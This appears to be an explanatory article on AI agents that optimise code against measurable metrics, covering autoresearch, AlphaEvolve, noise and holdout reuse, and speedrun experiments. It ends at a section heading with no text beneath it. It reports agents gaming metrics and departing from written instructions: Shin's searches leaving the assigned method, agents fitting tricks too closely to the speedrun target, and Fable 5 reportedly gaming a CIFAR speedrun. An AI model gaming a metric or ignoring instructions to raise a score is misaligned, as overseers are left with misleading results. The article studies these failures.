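# Automated optimisation by AI agents against measurable metrics, and the oversight it needs

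## What does it mean for AI agents to optimise a system against a metric?

Automated optimisation by AI agents means giving a language model a system it can change and a number to improve, then letting it make hundreds of attempts on its own. An agent is a language model that uses tools to edit files, run programs and read the results over many steps. The agent proposes a change, a program measures the effect, and the change stays only if the number improves. These steps repeat in a cycle called the optimisation loop. Engineers have automated parts of this loop for decades, and in 2025 and 2026 language models became good enough at writing code to propose the changes too.

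The best-known example is autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, published in March 2026. Its task is to improve the training of a small language model on a single graphics processor. Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, keeps the system to three files that matter. The first, prepare.py, contains the data preparation and the evaluator, the code that turns a trained model into a score, and the agent may not touch it. The second, train.py, contains the model and the training procedure, and there the agent may change anything. The third, program.md, contains instructions in plain English, and the human edits that one. A cycle runs like this:

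1. The agent reads the instructions and the results so far, settles on an idea and edits train.py. The edited file is a candidate, one version of the system that the loop will score.
2. The agent starts a training run, which stops after five minutes by the clock whatever the agent has changed.
3. The evaluator computes the metric, validation bits per byte: the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text that it did not train on. A model that predicts text well needs fewer bits, so lower is better.
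4. If the score has fallen, the edited file becomes the new starting point. If it has not, or if the run has crashed, the agent goes back to the previous version. Then it tries something else.

That makes about twelve experiments an hour and a hundred in a night, most of which don't produce a change worth keeping. An early plot reproduced on the website Garry's List shows 83 experiments and 15 kept changes. VentureBeat reports that 26 of 35 attempts failed or crashed in another user's overnight run on a small Apple computer.

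The five-minute limit affects which changes the agent finds. It makes experiments comparable, since a large model and a small one get the same time on the same machine, but it also means the score measures what a model can learn in five minutes on that machine. One of the first changes the agent kept was to halve the batch, the amount of text the model processes between updates, which lets more updates fit into the time. A reader on the discussion site Hacker News asked whether a change like that could speed up the start of training and hurt the model later on.

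*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger, though still fairly small, model, and its training time fell by 11%. The public leaderboard of the parent project, *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), records how long eight processors need to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a fixed set of tests. The record was 2.02 hours in early March 2026, and Karpathy later gave 1.8 hours as the starting point for a second round of autoresearch. So the changes as a group still helped on the larger model, but the total gain doesn't show how many of the 20 contributed. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, ran the same system overnight on a model for internal company data and reported a 19% gain after 37 experiments.

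Karpathy drew a much wider conclusion. In a post that Kahn quotes, he wrote that a swarm of agents can optimise "any metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate", and that if the metric is slow, they can use a proxy that is faster to evaluate. Read literally, the claim covers delivery routes, drug candidates, advertising and hospital rotas as much as neural networks. It still needs testing, because one short training script cannot settle it. Karpathy himself expects less from fields where results are harder to measure. The Decoder quotes him as saying, "Anything that feels softer is, like, worse."

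### The metric and the goal

Suppose a company runs a help desk and lets an agent rewrite the replies that customers receive. The goal is to solve customers' problems. The company can't observe this directly for every customer, so it counts how many write again within two days. That count is the metric, which the agent must lower. It is also a proxy, because it stands in for a goal that is slower, more expensive or impossible to measure. Each new set of replies is a candidate, and the evaluator is the program that sends it to a few hundred customers and counts how many write again.

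Suppose the agent starts sending replies so long and discouraging that customers give up. The count drops, but fewer people have had their problem solved. Raising the score without achieving the goal is called metric gaming, or reward hacking in technical papers. The agent need not intend to cheat, because the loop keeps whatever scores better, and a customer who has given up counts the same as one who is satisfied. The company could catch this with a held-out test, whose results the agent never sees and isn't scored on. For example, it could phone a random sample of customers a month later and ask whether the problem is gone.

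The last "kept improvement" in Autoresearch's first published plot changed the random seed from 42 to 137, as a reader on Hacker News pointed out. The seed is an arbitrary number that fixes the random choices in a training run. A lucky seed can lower the score, but we learn nothing from it about how to train a model.

Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, shows in more detail how a held-out test can change a result. Shin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, adapted Karpathy's files to combine 23 professional forecasts of euro-area growth into one forecast with the smallest possible error. Three separate searches, totalling 661 experiments, each beat the simple average of the forecasts on data up to 2016, with errors 14%, 49% and 19% smaller. After the searches had ended, Shin assembled data for 2017 to 2025 and scored each of the three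 winning programs on it once. The first two still beat the average, by 5% and 19%, but the third did 9% worse. Thirty-six quarters are too few to make any of these differences statistically secure, but all three programs lost a good part of their advantage.

Shin's logs also show that an agent can depart from its written instructions. The instructions file limited the agent to tuning one particular method without combining it with others, but also encouraged more radical approaches if progress stalled. As the easy gains ran out, all three searches moved away from the assigned method, some much further than others. A program can check mechanically whether the agent has edited the evaluator, but not whether it has followed an instruction written in English, and the agent may break that instruction to get a better score.

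### Chains, populations and trees

Autoresearch is a greedy search. In Shin's notation, where *S* is the score (here an error, so lower is better), the loop replaces its best script *τ*best with a candidate *τk* only if *S*(*τk*) < *S*(*τ*best). The search can get stuck when each possible edit on its own would raise the error, even if two edits together would produce a much better design.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind described ten months before autoresearch, avoids this by keeping many versions of a program. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built around a database of programs. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts open to change, and writes a function that gives any program one or more scores. The system draws a parent program from the database, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores and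 any background the user has added. A language model proposes edits to the parent. The system applies the edits, evaluators run the resulting child program, and the child enters the database with its scores. The evaluators can begin with small, easy tests and go on to harder ones only if the child does well, which saves a lot of computing on bad ideas.

The search then depends on how the system picks parents. If it always picked the top scorer, it would be a greedy chain again. AlphaEvolve borrows from two older techniques. MAP-Elites sorts programs by their features and keeps the best of each kind, so an unusual design survives as long as no similar one scores higher. The island model lets several subpopulations develop separately and occasionally exchange members. A mediocre program can therefore survive long enough to have excellent descendants. AlphaEvolve needed 15 mutations to reach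 one of the programs it used to find faster ways to multiply matrices.

Better language models also made each proposal more useful. Novikov and colleagues compare AlphaEvolve with its predecessor, FunSearch, which evolved a single function of at most 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a model. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. Because it has so few candidates, it can use around 100 hours of computing on each one.

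A third design, tree search, stores every version as a node in a tree and chooses which node to extend at each turn, so it can return to a branch it had abandoned.

A simple agent can optimise a metric almost as well as an elaborate one. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks, running each agent three times per task for 100 steps a run. All six used the same language model and code editor, so only their strategies differed. The AI Scientist v2, a four-stage tree search, had the best average improvement on held-out tests, 0.193 on a scale where 1 is the whole distance between the worst and best possible scores. Autoresearch, the simplest of the six, scored 0.192. The tree search with the strongest theoretical backing came last. OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, ranked in the middle. It produced the widest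 variety of solutions but stayed closest to the starting code.

The greedy chain did well on tasks where small edits often helped and stalled on tasks where they rarely did. Zou and colleagues then built an agent that starts greedily and branches out once progress stops, and it beat the other six. *ScienceFlow* (2026) describes a similar finding from earlier work on an agent for machine-learning competitions, where more advanced search policies added little if the agent had the same set of possible edits. The shape of the search seems secondary in deciding whether the loop suits a given problem.

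### Is this AutoML again?

The loop has several precursors. Evolutionary algorithms have long bred populations of candidates, mostly by random mutation. In A/B testing, a company shows two versions of a page to random groups of visitors and keeps the better one, but people usually write the versions. The closest precursor is AutoML, which automates the choice of a machine-learning model's design and its hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that must be fixed before training. Classical AutoML searches a given list of settings, each within a permitted range.

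Critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML. One commenter on Hacker News called the trend "reinventing hyper-parameter tuning". Karpathy called that view "wrong and short-sighted". In a post that Kahn quotes, he wrote that earlier automated searches for network designs were "totally useless by comparison", because his approach uses a language model that writes arbitrary code, learns from previous experiments and has access to the internet.

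In another Hacker News thread he listed three differences. The agent can change any code, so there is no longer a fixed set of hyperparameters. It works in sequence and can narrow in on a good value, whereas a standard sweep tries many values in parallel. It also needs no human in the loop. The last two differences are weaker than they seem, because Bayesian optimisation, a standard AutoML method, also uses earlier trials to choose the next one and runs unattended, so his argument depends mainly on the first. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) similarly argues that agents that only adjust numbers within a fixed design offer little beyond the older tools.

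Karpathy conceded that, without more specific instructions, his agent mostly did something like tuning. For the second round, he told it to draw ideas from modded-nanogpt, another project for fast training. Training time fell from 1.8 to 1.65 hours, and some of the gain came from new network components that tuning existing settings could not have added. A sceptic in the same thread replied that Bayesian optimisation would have found the vast majority of the agent's changes much faster.

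*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) tests this on autoresearch itself. Each method had 24 hours of training time and three attempts with different seeds, starting from a score of about 0.991. The classical methods searched 14 settings from the training script, within ranges the researchers chose.

| Method | What it could change | Average best score (lower is better) |
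|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | Any training code | 0.9814 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | Any training code | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a classical method | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

An agent confined to the list did worse than chance because it settled early on a narrow region. When it could also edit code, it came close to the classical methods. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that even Opus 4.6 fell short of TPE, but the gap of 0.0002 is about a tenth of the variation between seeds, so it seems fairer to call the result a tie. The best performer was Centaur, a hybrid in which a classical optimiser proposes the settings and, on 30% of trials, passes its internal statistics to a language model that may overrule it.

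The choice of language model mattered most for code editing. On the fixed list of settings, a model with 0.8 billion parameters did as well as one with 27 billion. When the agent edited code, the small model made no improvement (0.9910), the 27-billion model made a fair amount, and Opus 4.6 made the most. Centaur also gained, but only from the strongest model, scoring 0.9763 with the 27-billion model and 0.9739 with Opus 4.6. All of these were models of early 2026. Where someone can list the settings and their ranges in advance, the classical tools work about as well as an agent that edits code, without the cost of running a language model. Karpathy's claim matters for problems where nobody can write that list.

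## What must be true of a problem before the loop can work?

Karpathy's claim requires only that the metric be reasonably efficient to evaluate. Speed matters a great deal, but a problem must meet five other conditions. The score must be repeatable, so that the same candidate gets roughly the same result twice, and it must track the goal. The agent must be able to change whatever limits the result. Someone must be able to undo a bad trial, and the trial must not alter the world it measures.

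In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. This is also known as the verifier's rule. Sudoku puzzles are much easier to check than to solve. A diet takes a moment to invent, but finding out whether it helps takes years. Wei's ideal task has five properties: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check correlates tightly with quality, and it gives a graded score that ranks solutions. Finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 smaller ones, the kind of problem AlphaEvolve works on, has all five. People can also make a task easier to verify by preparing for it, for example by writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests.

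The other list comes from computer scientists at Berkeley who used OpenEvolve to improve schedulers, load balancers and similar software. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) say a problem should allow isolated changes and reliable, efficient evaluation. They expect the method to help less where an existing solver, such as one for integer linear programming, can find the answer directly.

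The lists differ partly because Wei is writing about training a model, which takes a huge number of small updates, while Cheng and colleagues are using a fixed model to search for one good program. Autoresearch's five-minute test is far too slow for Wei's list but easily fast enough for Cheng and colleagues' list. Wei's "low noise" also combines two separate problems. Repeating a measurement reduces random error but doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. Neither list requires a trial to be reversible or free of outside effects, presumably because puzzles and test servers rarely raise either problem.

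### The score is fast and cheap

The time per trial determines how much searching a loop can do. The last column uses 700 trials because Karpathy's agent ran roughly that many in two days.

| Time per trial | Trials per week | Time for 700 trials in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2,016 | 2.4 days |
| 15 hours | 11 | 14 months |
| 1 year (one clinical follow-up) | 0.02 | 700 years |

Running trials side by side produces more results without adding rounds of learning. A hospital could follow 100 groups of patients for the same year and get 100 results at the end, but it would have completed only one round, because no group's treatment could draw on another group's result.

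Most of the case studies by Cheng and colleagues meet this condition, with searches that took a few hours and cost at most tens of dollars. Compressing the weights of a neural network does not, because each cycle takes more than 12 hours. Cheng and colleagues point out that if each evaluation costs hundreds of dollars, a search of a thousand or so steps costs hundreds of thousands. Some work cannot be scored automatically. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested agents on research questions from unpublished papers, and the papers' original authors had to read and review what the agents wrote.

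### The score is repeatable

Suppose an agent tries 100 changes, none of which has any effect, and each measurement has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.5%. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The best candidate therefore appears about 2.5 × 0.5% = 1.25% better than the original because of measurement error.

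The loop would also keep several useless changes on the way there, so its log would look like steady progress. The tenth candidate has a one-in-ten chance of being the best so far, and the hundredth has a one-in-a-hundred chance. After allowing for candidates that fail to beat the original, these chances add up to four or five kept changes.

One remedy is to run each candidate several times and average the scores, which divides the error by the square root of the number of runs. With four runs, the standard deviation falls to 0.25% and the best apparent gain to about 0.63%. Another is to accept a candidate only if it improves the score by a minimum amount. The table shows the effect of each, assuming that the original's score is known precisely from many earlier runs and that the loop compares every candidate with the original.

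| Rule for keeping a change | Useless changes kept, per 100 | Chance of keeping at least one useless change | Chance of keeping a real 1% gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, any gain | 50 | Almost certain | 98% |
| One run, gain of at least 1% | 2.3 | 90% | 50% |
| One run, gain of at least 1.5% | 0.13 | 13% | 16% |
| Four runs, gain of at least 0.75% | 0.13 | 13% | 84% |

A strict threshold alone rejects most false gains, but it also rejects most real gains of 1%. Running each candidate four times makes a lower threshold safe but quadruples the number of runs. A compromise that needs fewer runs is to test every candidate once and repeat only those that look good.

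The problem gets worse as a run goes on, because real gains shrink while the noise stays the same. *Rehearse* (2026) reports that in one set of optimisation logs, the share of changes that helped fell from 70% in the first two iterations to 43% from the sixth onwards, and the average gain from those helpful changes fell from 3.6% to 0.3%. In the example above, a gain of 0.3% would be smaller than the typical error of a single run.

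Fixing the random seed makes the score repeatable, but a change may improve the score only because it suits that seed. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, trained seven extra models to find out whether gains as small as 0.3% could be noise, and found that the random starting weights mattered quite a lot. Autoresearch had kept a change of seed from 42 to 137 as an improvement, but Karpathy noted that it didn't help in a later session.

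Robot test results are noisier still. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), 20 of 51 tasks changed outcome across three runs of an unchanged system. The totals were still 30, 30 and 31 passes because the changes cancelled out. With 33 tasks run once each, the researchers could reliably detect only gains of about 25 percentage points or more, and three runs lowered that threshold to 14. Their rule for keeping a change is deliberately loose, and a change with no effect passes about 28% of the time. They accept this because they base all their claims on separate held-out tasks.

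*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a stricter system, which first measures how much the score varies between seeds and credits an improvement only if it exceeds that variation by a set margin. The system then reverts each changed setting in the winning configuration individually to see which ones contributed.

Statisticians call the inflated score of a selected winner the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give its average size, for a fresh set of test items, as

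overstatement = (1 − *h*²) × *σ* × *κ*.

Here *σ* is the spread of the candidates' measured scores, *h*² is the share of the variance in those scores that comes from real differences, and *κ* is the expected maximum for the number of candidates (1.03 for four, 1.77 for 16, about 2.5 for 100). For the 100 useless changes, *h*² is zero and the formula gives the full 1.25%. If half the variance came from real differences, the winner would lose half its lead over the average candidate on a new test.

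They then ran such loops, with small Qwen language models rewriting their own instructions. When the loop chose between versions on 16 test items, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out items. With 256 test items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In some runs that started from an already good instruction, scores in the 16-item loops rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while the real changes were −2.2 and 0.0.

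### How a test set wears out

These loops reused the same items, which causes a further problem even when each score is exact. From every score, the agent learns a little about which answers score well on this particular test, and it uses that to design the next candidate. After enough rounds, the candidates may suit the test better than they suit the goal. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studies how an analyst can safely keep reusing one held-out set when each new question depends on the earlier answers.

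Whether candidates depend on earlier results makes a large difference. If someone writes down *k* candidates before seeing any results and scores them on *n* items, then with 95% confidence every measured accuracy is within √(ln(40*k*)/(2*n*)) of the true one. With 10,000 items, this margin is 1.4 percentage points for one candidate and only 2.3 for a thousand.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how badly this can fail when candidates depend on earlier scores. An attacker on a yes-or-no test of *n* items submits *k* sets of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote on each item. Each surviving set matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The score rises above 50% by an amount proportional to √(*k*/*n*), although the attacker has learned nothing about the subject. With 1,000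 submissions and 4,000 items, the combined guesses score about 61%.

Their defence, the Ladder, releases less information:

1. The organiser chooses a step size, say one percentage point, and publishes the best score so far.
2. When a new submission arrives, the organiser scores it privately.
3. If it beats the published best by more than the step, the organiser publishes its score, rounded to the nearest step.
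4. Otherwise the organiser publishes the old best again.

The Ladder sets a minimum improvement threshold and hides the scores of submissions that miss it. The published best score can rise only a limited number of steps between 0 and 100%, so an attacker learns very little. With a suitable step size, the worst-case error of that score after *k* submissions, tested on *n* examples, is of the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), which barely rises as submissions accumulate. An ordinary keep-if-better loop also accepts only improvements, but most such loops show the agent every score.

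A more general bound explains why this works. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) gives a version taken from Dwork and colleagues. The bound depends on how much information from the test reaches the final candidate, so extra queries loosen it only if they reveal more information. If all that information fits into *b* bits and the test has *n* examples, then with 95% confidence the measured and true accuracy differ by at most √((0.69*b* + 3.7)/(2*n*)).

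Bertran and colleagues tested this by having agents built on Claude Opus develop models for eight machine-learning datasets, for up to several hundred iterations. The agents could see their validation scores but not the validation data, and the scores stayed close to held-out performance on all eight. Telling the agents only whether each model beat the previous best worked equally well or slightly better. When the researchers gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

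Bertran and colleagues used much larger validation sets than Hu and Tang, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Most of Bertran and colleagues' sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, while Hu and Tang's had 16 to 256. Hu and Tang also examined GEPA, a program that improves prompts, over 1,000 to 2,750 scoring calls per run. When GEPA started from a strong prompt and used 16 validation items, its own scores rose by 25 points on two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. With 256 items, its scores rose by 3.0 and 3.7 points, and the real gains were 0.8 and 1.9. A large test that the agent cannot read seems to stay reliable over hundreds of queries, while a tiny one becomes misleading almost immediately.

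Large tests still let some useless changes through. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran loops of 200 rounds, with up to eight candidates per round, all scored on the same 2,000 examples. Nearly 20% of the changes that a plain best-of-eight rule accepted brought no real improvement. Their method, REUSE, reports to the agent only which candidate won, if any, and requires stronger evidence as the number of possible histories grows. It accepted no false improvements in 30 runs.

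The final systems were almost equally good, though, with real gains of 7.04 percentage points under the plain rule and 7.02 under REUSE. Hu and Tang likewise found that stricter acceptance rules did not improve whole runs. So false improvements may do little harm to the final system and mainly make the record of what worked less reliable. They also leave unneeded changes in the system, which is why Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance* recommends strong evidence before adopting a new best configuration.

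The simplest protection is a held-out test. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest versions on 64 unused items, using about a tenth of the resources of a 16-item search. This removed the average bias, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. According to *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026), most automated research systems use one score both to steer the search and to certify its result. The paper recommends copying fuzz testing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs. An easily computed signal guides the choice of inputs, and a separate, protected check determines whether something has gone wrong.

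None of this matters when passing the test is all the problem requires. For example, if the problem is to fit 11 hexagons inside a smaller hexagon than before, an arrangement that does so is a solution even if the method that found it works for no other shape.

### The score tracks the goal

A load balancer meets this condition. Its purpose is to distribute requests so that servers share the work evenly, and a program can measure how unevenly they share it. If every request still reaches a server that offers the same service, the new version is as correct as the old one.

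The loop needs a way to check that a solution is correct, and this can be missing when an agent rewrites a query plan, the steps a database follows to answer a query. Speed is easy to measure, but Cheng and colleagues note that there is no general way to check that an arbitrary new plan returns the same results. A plan that silently dropped some rows could therefore be selected because it ran faster.

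People may also not know which faults to look for. The essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* argues that most everyday products are bad in ways buyers don't notice unless they research them closely, so makers have little reason to fix those faults. If that is right, many goals are harder to score than they look. Even a good metric can become a worse measure of its goal once a loop optimises hard for it.

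### When a cheap stand-in is good enough

When a metric is slow to measure, Karpathy suggests using a faster proxy, such as a simulator, a smaller model or a shorter run. The proxy must rank the best candidates in roughly the right order, but it doesn't have to predict their real scores.

A simple model can estimate how useful an imperfect stand-in is. Suppose the real effects of the candidates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1%. Choosing the best of 100 on the real measure gains about 2.5%. Choosing on a stand-in whose scores correlate at 0.6 with the real ones gains 0.6 times as much, or 1.5%. Testing nine or ten candidates on the real measure would gain the same 1.5%. This stand-in is therefore worth using if it is more than about ten times faster than the real measure, and many simulators are far faster than that. The calculation assumes that the correlation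 holds among the top scorers, where a search is most likely to break it.

Gains can fail to carry over because the simulator leaves something out, the test cases are too narrow, or the scale changes. A simulator that Cheng and colleagues used for database scheduling assumes that every operation takes the same time, so a schedule could score very well there and do badly on a real database with some slow operations. When the same team evaluated a scheduler for cheap, interruptible cloud machines on a single pattern of availability, the evolved program did worse on other patterns. Karpathy's changes, taken together, still helped on a somewhat larger model, but that doesn't guarantee they would help on a much larger one or in a run of several days.

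Cheng and colleagues recommend a cascade of tests like AlphaEvolve's, from a rough cost model through more detailed simulators to the real system. Testing some rejected candidates on the real system is also worthwhile. If they do about as well as the winners, the earlier tests are not separating better candidates from worse ones.

### The agent can change what matters

Schedulers, cache managers and load balancers suit the loop because a small, separate piece of code determines how well they perform. Consensus protocols, which keep many computers in agreement when some of them fail, do not suit it, because their behaviour depends on how stored data, network messages and failure detection interact. An improvement may therefore require matching edits in several places.

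This condition depends partly on the agent. Cheng and colleagues based it on the language models of 2025, which were more reliable with small amounts of code, and they expected its limits to widen. But a better language model cannot help if the agent is not allowed to change the part that needs fixing. Autoresearch's agent, for example, may not change the data preparation, so if poor data is holding back the model it is training, rewriting the training code will not fix the problem.

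### Someone can undo a bad trial

About 680 of Karpathy's roughly 700 experiments led to no useful change, so the loop discards most of its trials. Discarding a trial takes no effort in autoresearch, and Bibas, in notes on the project, lists automatic reversal among the things that make its experiments practical. For larger systems, Cheng and colleagues suggest running trials in copies, such as cloned databases or lightweight virtual machines, that the evaluator can quickly reset.

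A loop with a 97% failure rate is acceptable only where failures are harmless. A drug trial fails this condition because doctors can stop giving a harmful dose but may not be able to reverse the harm. Live software can fail it too, because restoring yesterday's code does not bring back the customer records that today's code deleted or recall the emails it sent.

### The trial leaves the world unchanged

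Training runs don't change a fixed collection of text, so candidate 700 faces the same test as candidate 1. In the earlier help desk example, however, customers who receive discouraging replies in one trial may write less often during the next, whatever the new replies say. The second candidate then gets credit for a drop in messages that the first one caused.

The company could use new customers for each trial and compare them with a control group that gets the old replies. But at 300 customers a trial, 700 trials would need 210,000 customers. And if the trials affect everyone, as when a shop's new prices lead its rivals to change theirs, later trials take place in a different market from the first, even with new customers.

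## What have agents improved in computing and AI research?

Computing infrastructure meets most of the conditions for a working loop, and AlphaEvolve has improved several parts of Google's. Its best-known practical result is a function for Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that runs out of memory can't take another job, even if some of its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve wrote a short function that ranks the available machines for each waiting job, and the evaluator scored every version in a simulator that replays past workloads. According to Novikov and colleagues, the winning function recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The simulator was only a proxy for the live system, but measurements after Google put the function into use agreed with its results.

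AlphaEvolve also optimised kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a chip, such as matrix multiplication. One of these kernels splits large matrices into blocks, and the best block size depends on the shape of the matrices. With AlphaEvolve's rule for choosing the size, the kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the rule Google's engineers had written. This cut the training time of Gemini, Google's main language model, by 1%, which implies that the kernel took up about a twentieth of that time. AlphaEvolve also sped up a version of FlashAttention, a routine that specialists had already tuned heavily, by 32%.

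Cheng and colleagues got large gains from OpenEvolve for a few dollars. One of their problems involved language models that consist partly of "experts", sub-networks of which each piece of text activates only a few. Popular experts overload the processors they run on, so a load balancer copies them and spreads the copies around. The open-source balancer from the Chinese company DeepSeek took about 540 milliseconds to rearrange them, and a private version from another AI laboratory took 19.6 milliseconds. After a search of about five hours that cost less than $10, the evolved program took 3.7 milliseconds and spread the load as evenly. It was about 146 times as fast as DeepSeek's version but about five times as fast as the private one, which was the best the researchers could find, so the choice of baseline can greatly change the apparent size of a gain.

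Their other example is a policy for renting cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time. Because the job has a deadline, the policy must set when to wait for a cheap machine and when to pay for a reliable one. The best published policy, Uniform Progress, uses the reliable machine whenever the job falls behind a steady pace. The evolved policy saved 7% more than Uniform Progress on average, and up to 16% more on some workloads. It came from another five-hour search, which cost at most $20.

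### The nanoGPT speedrun

AI training is a harder test because human experts have competed for years on some of its problems. In the nanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a 124-million-parameter language model until its error falls to a fixed target. The speedrun is run by the modded-nanogpt project, which Karpathy's agent drew on in its second round. Contestants on the main track compete on time. There is also an optimiser track, where the goal is to use the fewest training steps and contestants may change only the optimiser (the rule that updates the model's weights after each batch) and a few related settings.

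In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Prime Intellect reports giving two agents, Claude Code running Opus 4.7 and Codex running GPT-5.5, two weeks to work on the speedrun's optimiser track. They made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 GPU hours. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps and Codex in 2,950, compared with a human record of 2,990.

The agents relied heavily on people for this. They could read the methods that human contestants were publishing at the time, and both final designs used Contra-Muon, one contestant's modification of the standard optimiser, Muon. Neither agent reliably checked for new entries during a session, and Claude found Contra-Muon only because the team had to restart the agent. In another session, the team accepted only ideas that passed a novelty check, and neither agent beat the baseline.

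The agents sometimes rejected a new optimiser without first adjusting the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Prime Intellect says they may have dropped SOAP, a published alternative to Muon, too early in the first session. SOAP later became part of both final designs. The agents also tended to add components and rarely removed any. A thorough round of removing components and retuning Claude's last design saved about 20 steps.

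Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, reports a test of 18 models over 153 runs without internet access, the longest of which lasted more than a week. The agents started from a design that needed 3,290 steps, compared with a claimed 2,600 for the best human entry. A new design counted only if its average error over eight runs beat the target by a margin that luck would produce about once in a thousand tries. The agents could not change the seeds for those runs.

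| Model | Fewest steps | Share of the gap to the human record closed | Days of agent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 |

GPT-5.5, which was used in both experiments, got down to 2,950 steps in May with access to human methods, but only to 3,234 in August without them. The comparison is rough because the August run was much shorter and the check was stricter, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the human methods accounted for much of the improvement in May.

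Small differences in the table mean little, because two runs of the same model were typically about 54 steps apart after a day and the team continued only the most promising run for each model. Fable 5 and Opus 5 still led when Prime Intellect compared the models at equal time, number of experiments or amount of generated text.

Nearly all the models came up with similar ideas, but the stronger ones ran better experiments. They repeated borderline results on several seeds, retried ideas they had rejected, and removed parts that had stopped helping. Fable 5 even tested pairs of changes that made the result worse separately but improved it together, which a greedy chain would miss. It had reached 3,010 steps after one day, and half of its total gain came during the following week. But none of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method.

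### Comparing agents with people by cost

In July 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested agents on the timed track and compared them with people by cost. It proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and people achieve the same improvement. Let *A*(*x*) be the percentage by which the agent has cut training time after spending *x* dollars, and let *H*(*x*) be the cut that people would achieve with the same money. The horizon is the *x* at which

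*A*(*x*) = *H*(*x*).

The agent achieves more than people when the budget is smaller and less when it is larger. The definition assumes that agents run out of improvements sooner than people, and it will no longer work if that changes.

To estimate *H*, METR interviewed two of the most successful contestants and had a language model judge the effort behind other entries. Both methods suggested very roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then ran six models, using the March 2026 record as their starting point, which trained the network in about 86 seconds. Each model could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including GPU costs.

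The horizons ranged from $0 for GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 to $3,300 for Opus 4.8. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 logged progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their programs, so these agents had only selected lucky results. The other four models had horizons of $600 or more. Opus 4.8's final program cut training time by about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5's cut it by about 1%. Those gains are equivalent to one or two typical human contributions.

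Not all of the repeatable gains were useful. Opus 4.8 stopped training as soon as the measured error reached the target. GPT-5.5 froze part of the network once the error came within about 0.001 of the target. The maintainer of the speedrun would reject both tricks as brittle because they fit this particular target too closely. The maintainer judged only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's fit to adopt. The best change was GPT-5.5's overhaul of how the program loads its data, which the agent found by timing each step of training. The maintainer described most of the rest as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

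The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human effort:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR thinks its middle estimate probably leaves out some human work, such as the earlier research that contestants drew on. If so, the true horizons are longer. The agents also wasted money on experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of most runs' costs, but METR doubts that a more economical set-up would have raised the final speedup much. These results are already somewhat dated. Opus 4.8, METR's best performer, closed less than half as much of the gap as Fable 5 did in Prime Intellect's August test.

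Fable 5's results need checking too. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 both set a record and gamed the metric in the CIFAR speedrun, a contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on one GPU as quickly as possible.

### Agents as alignment researchers

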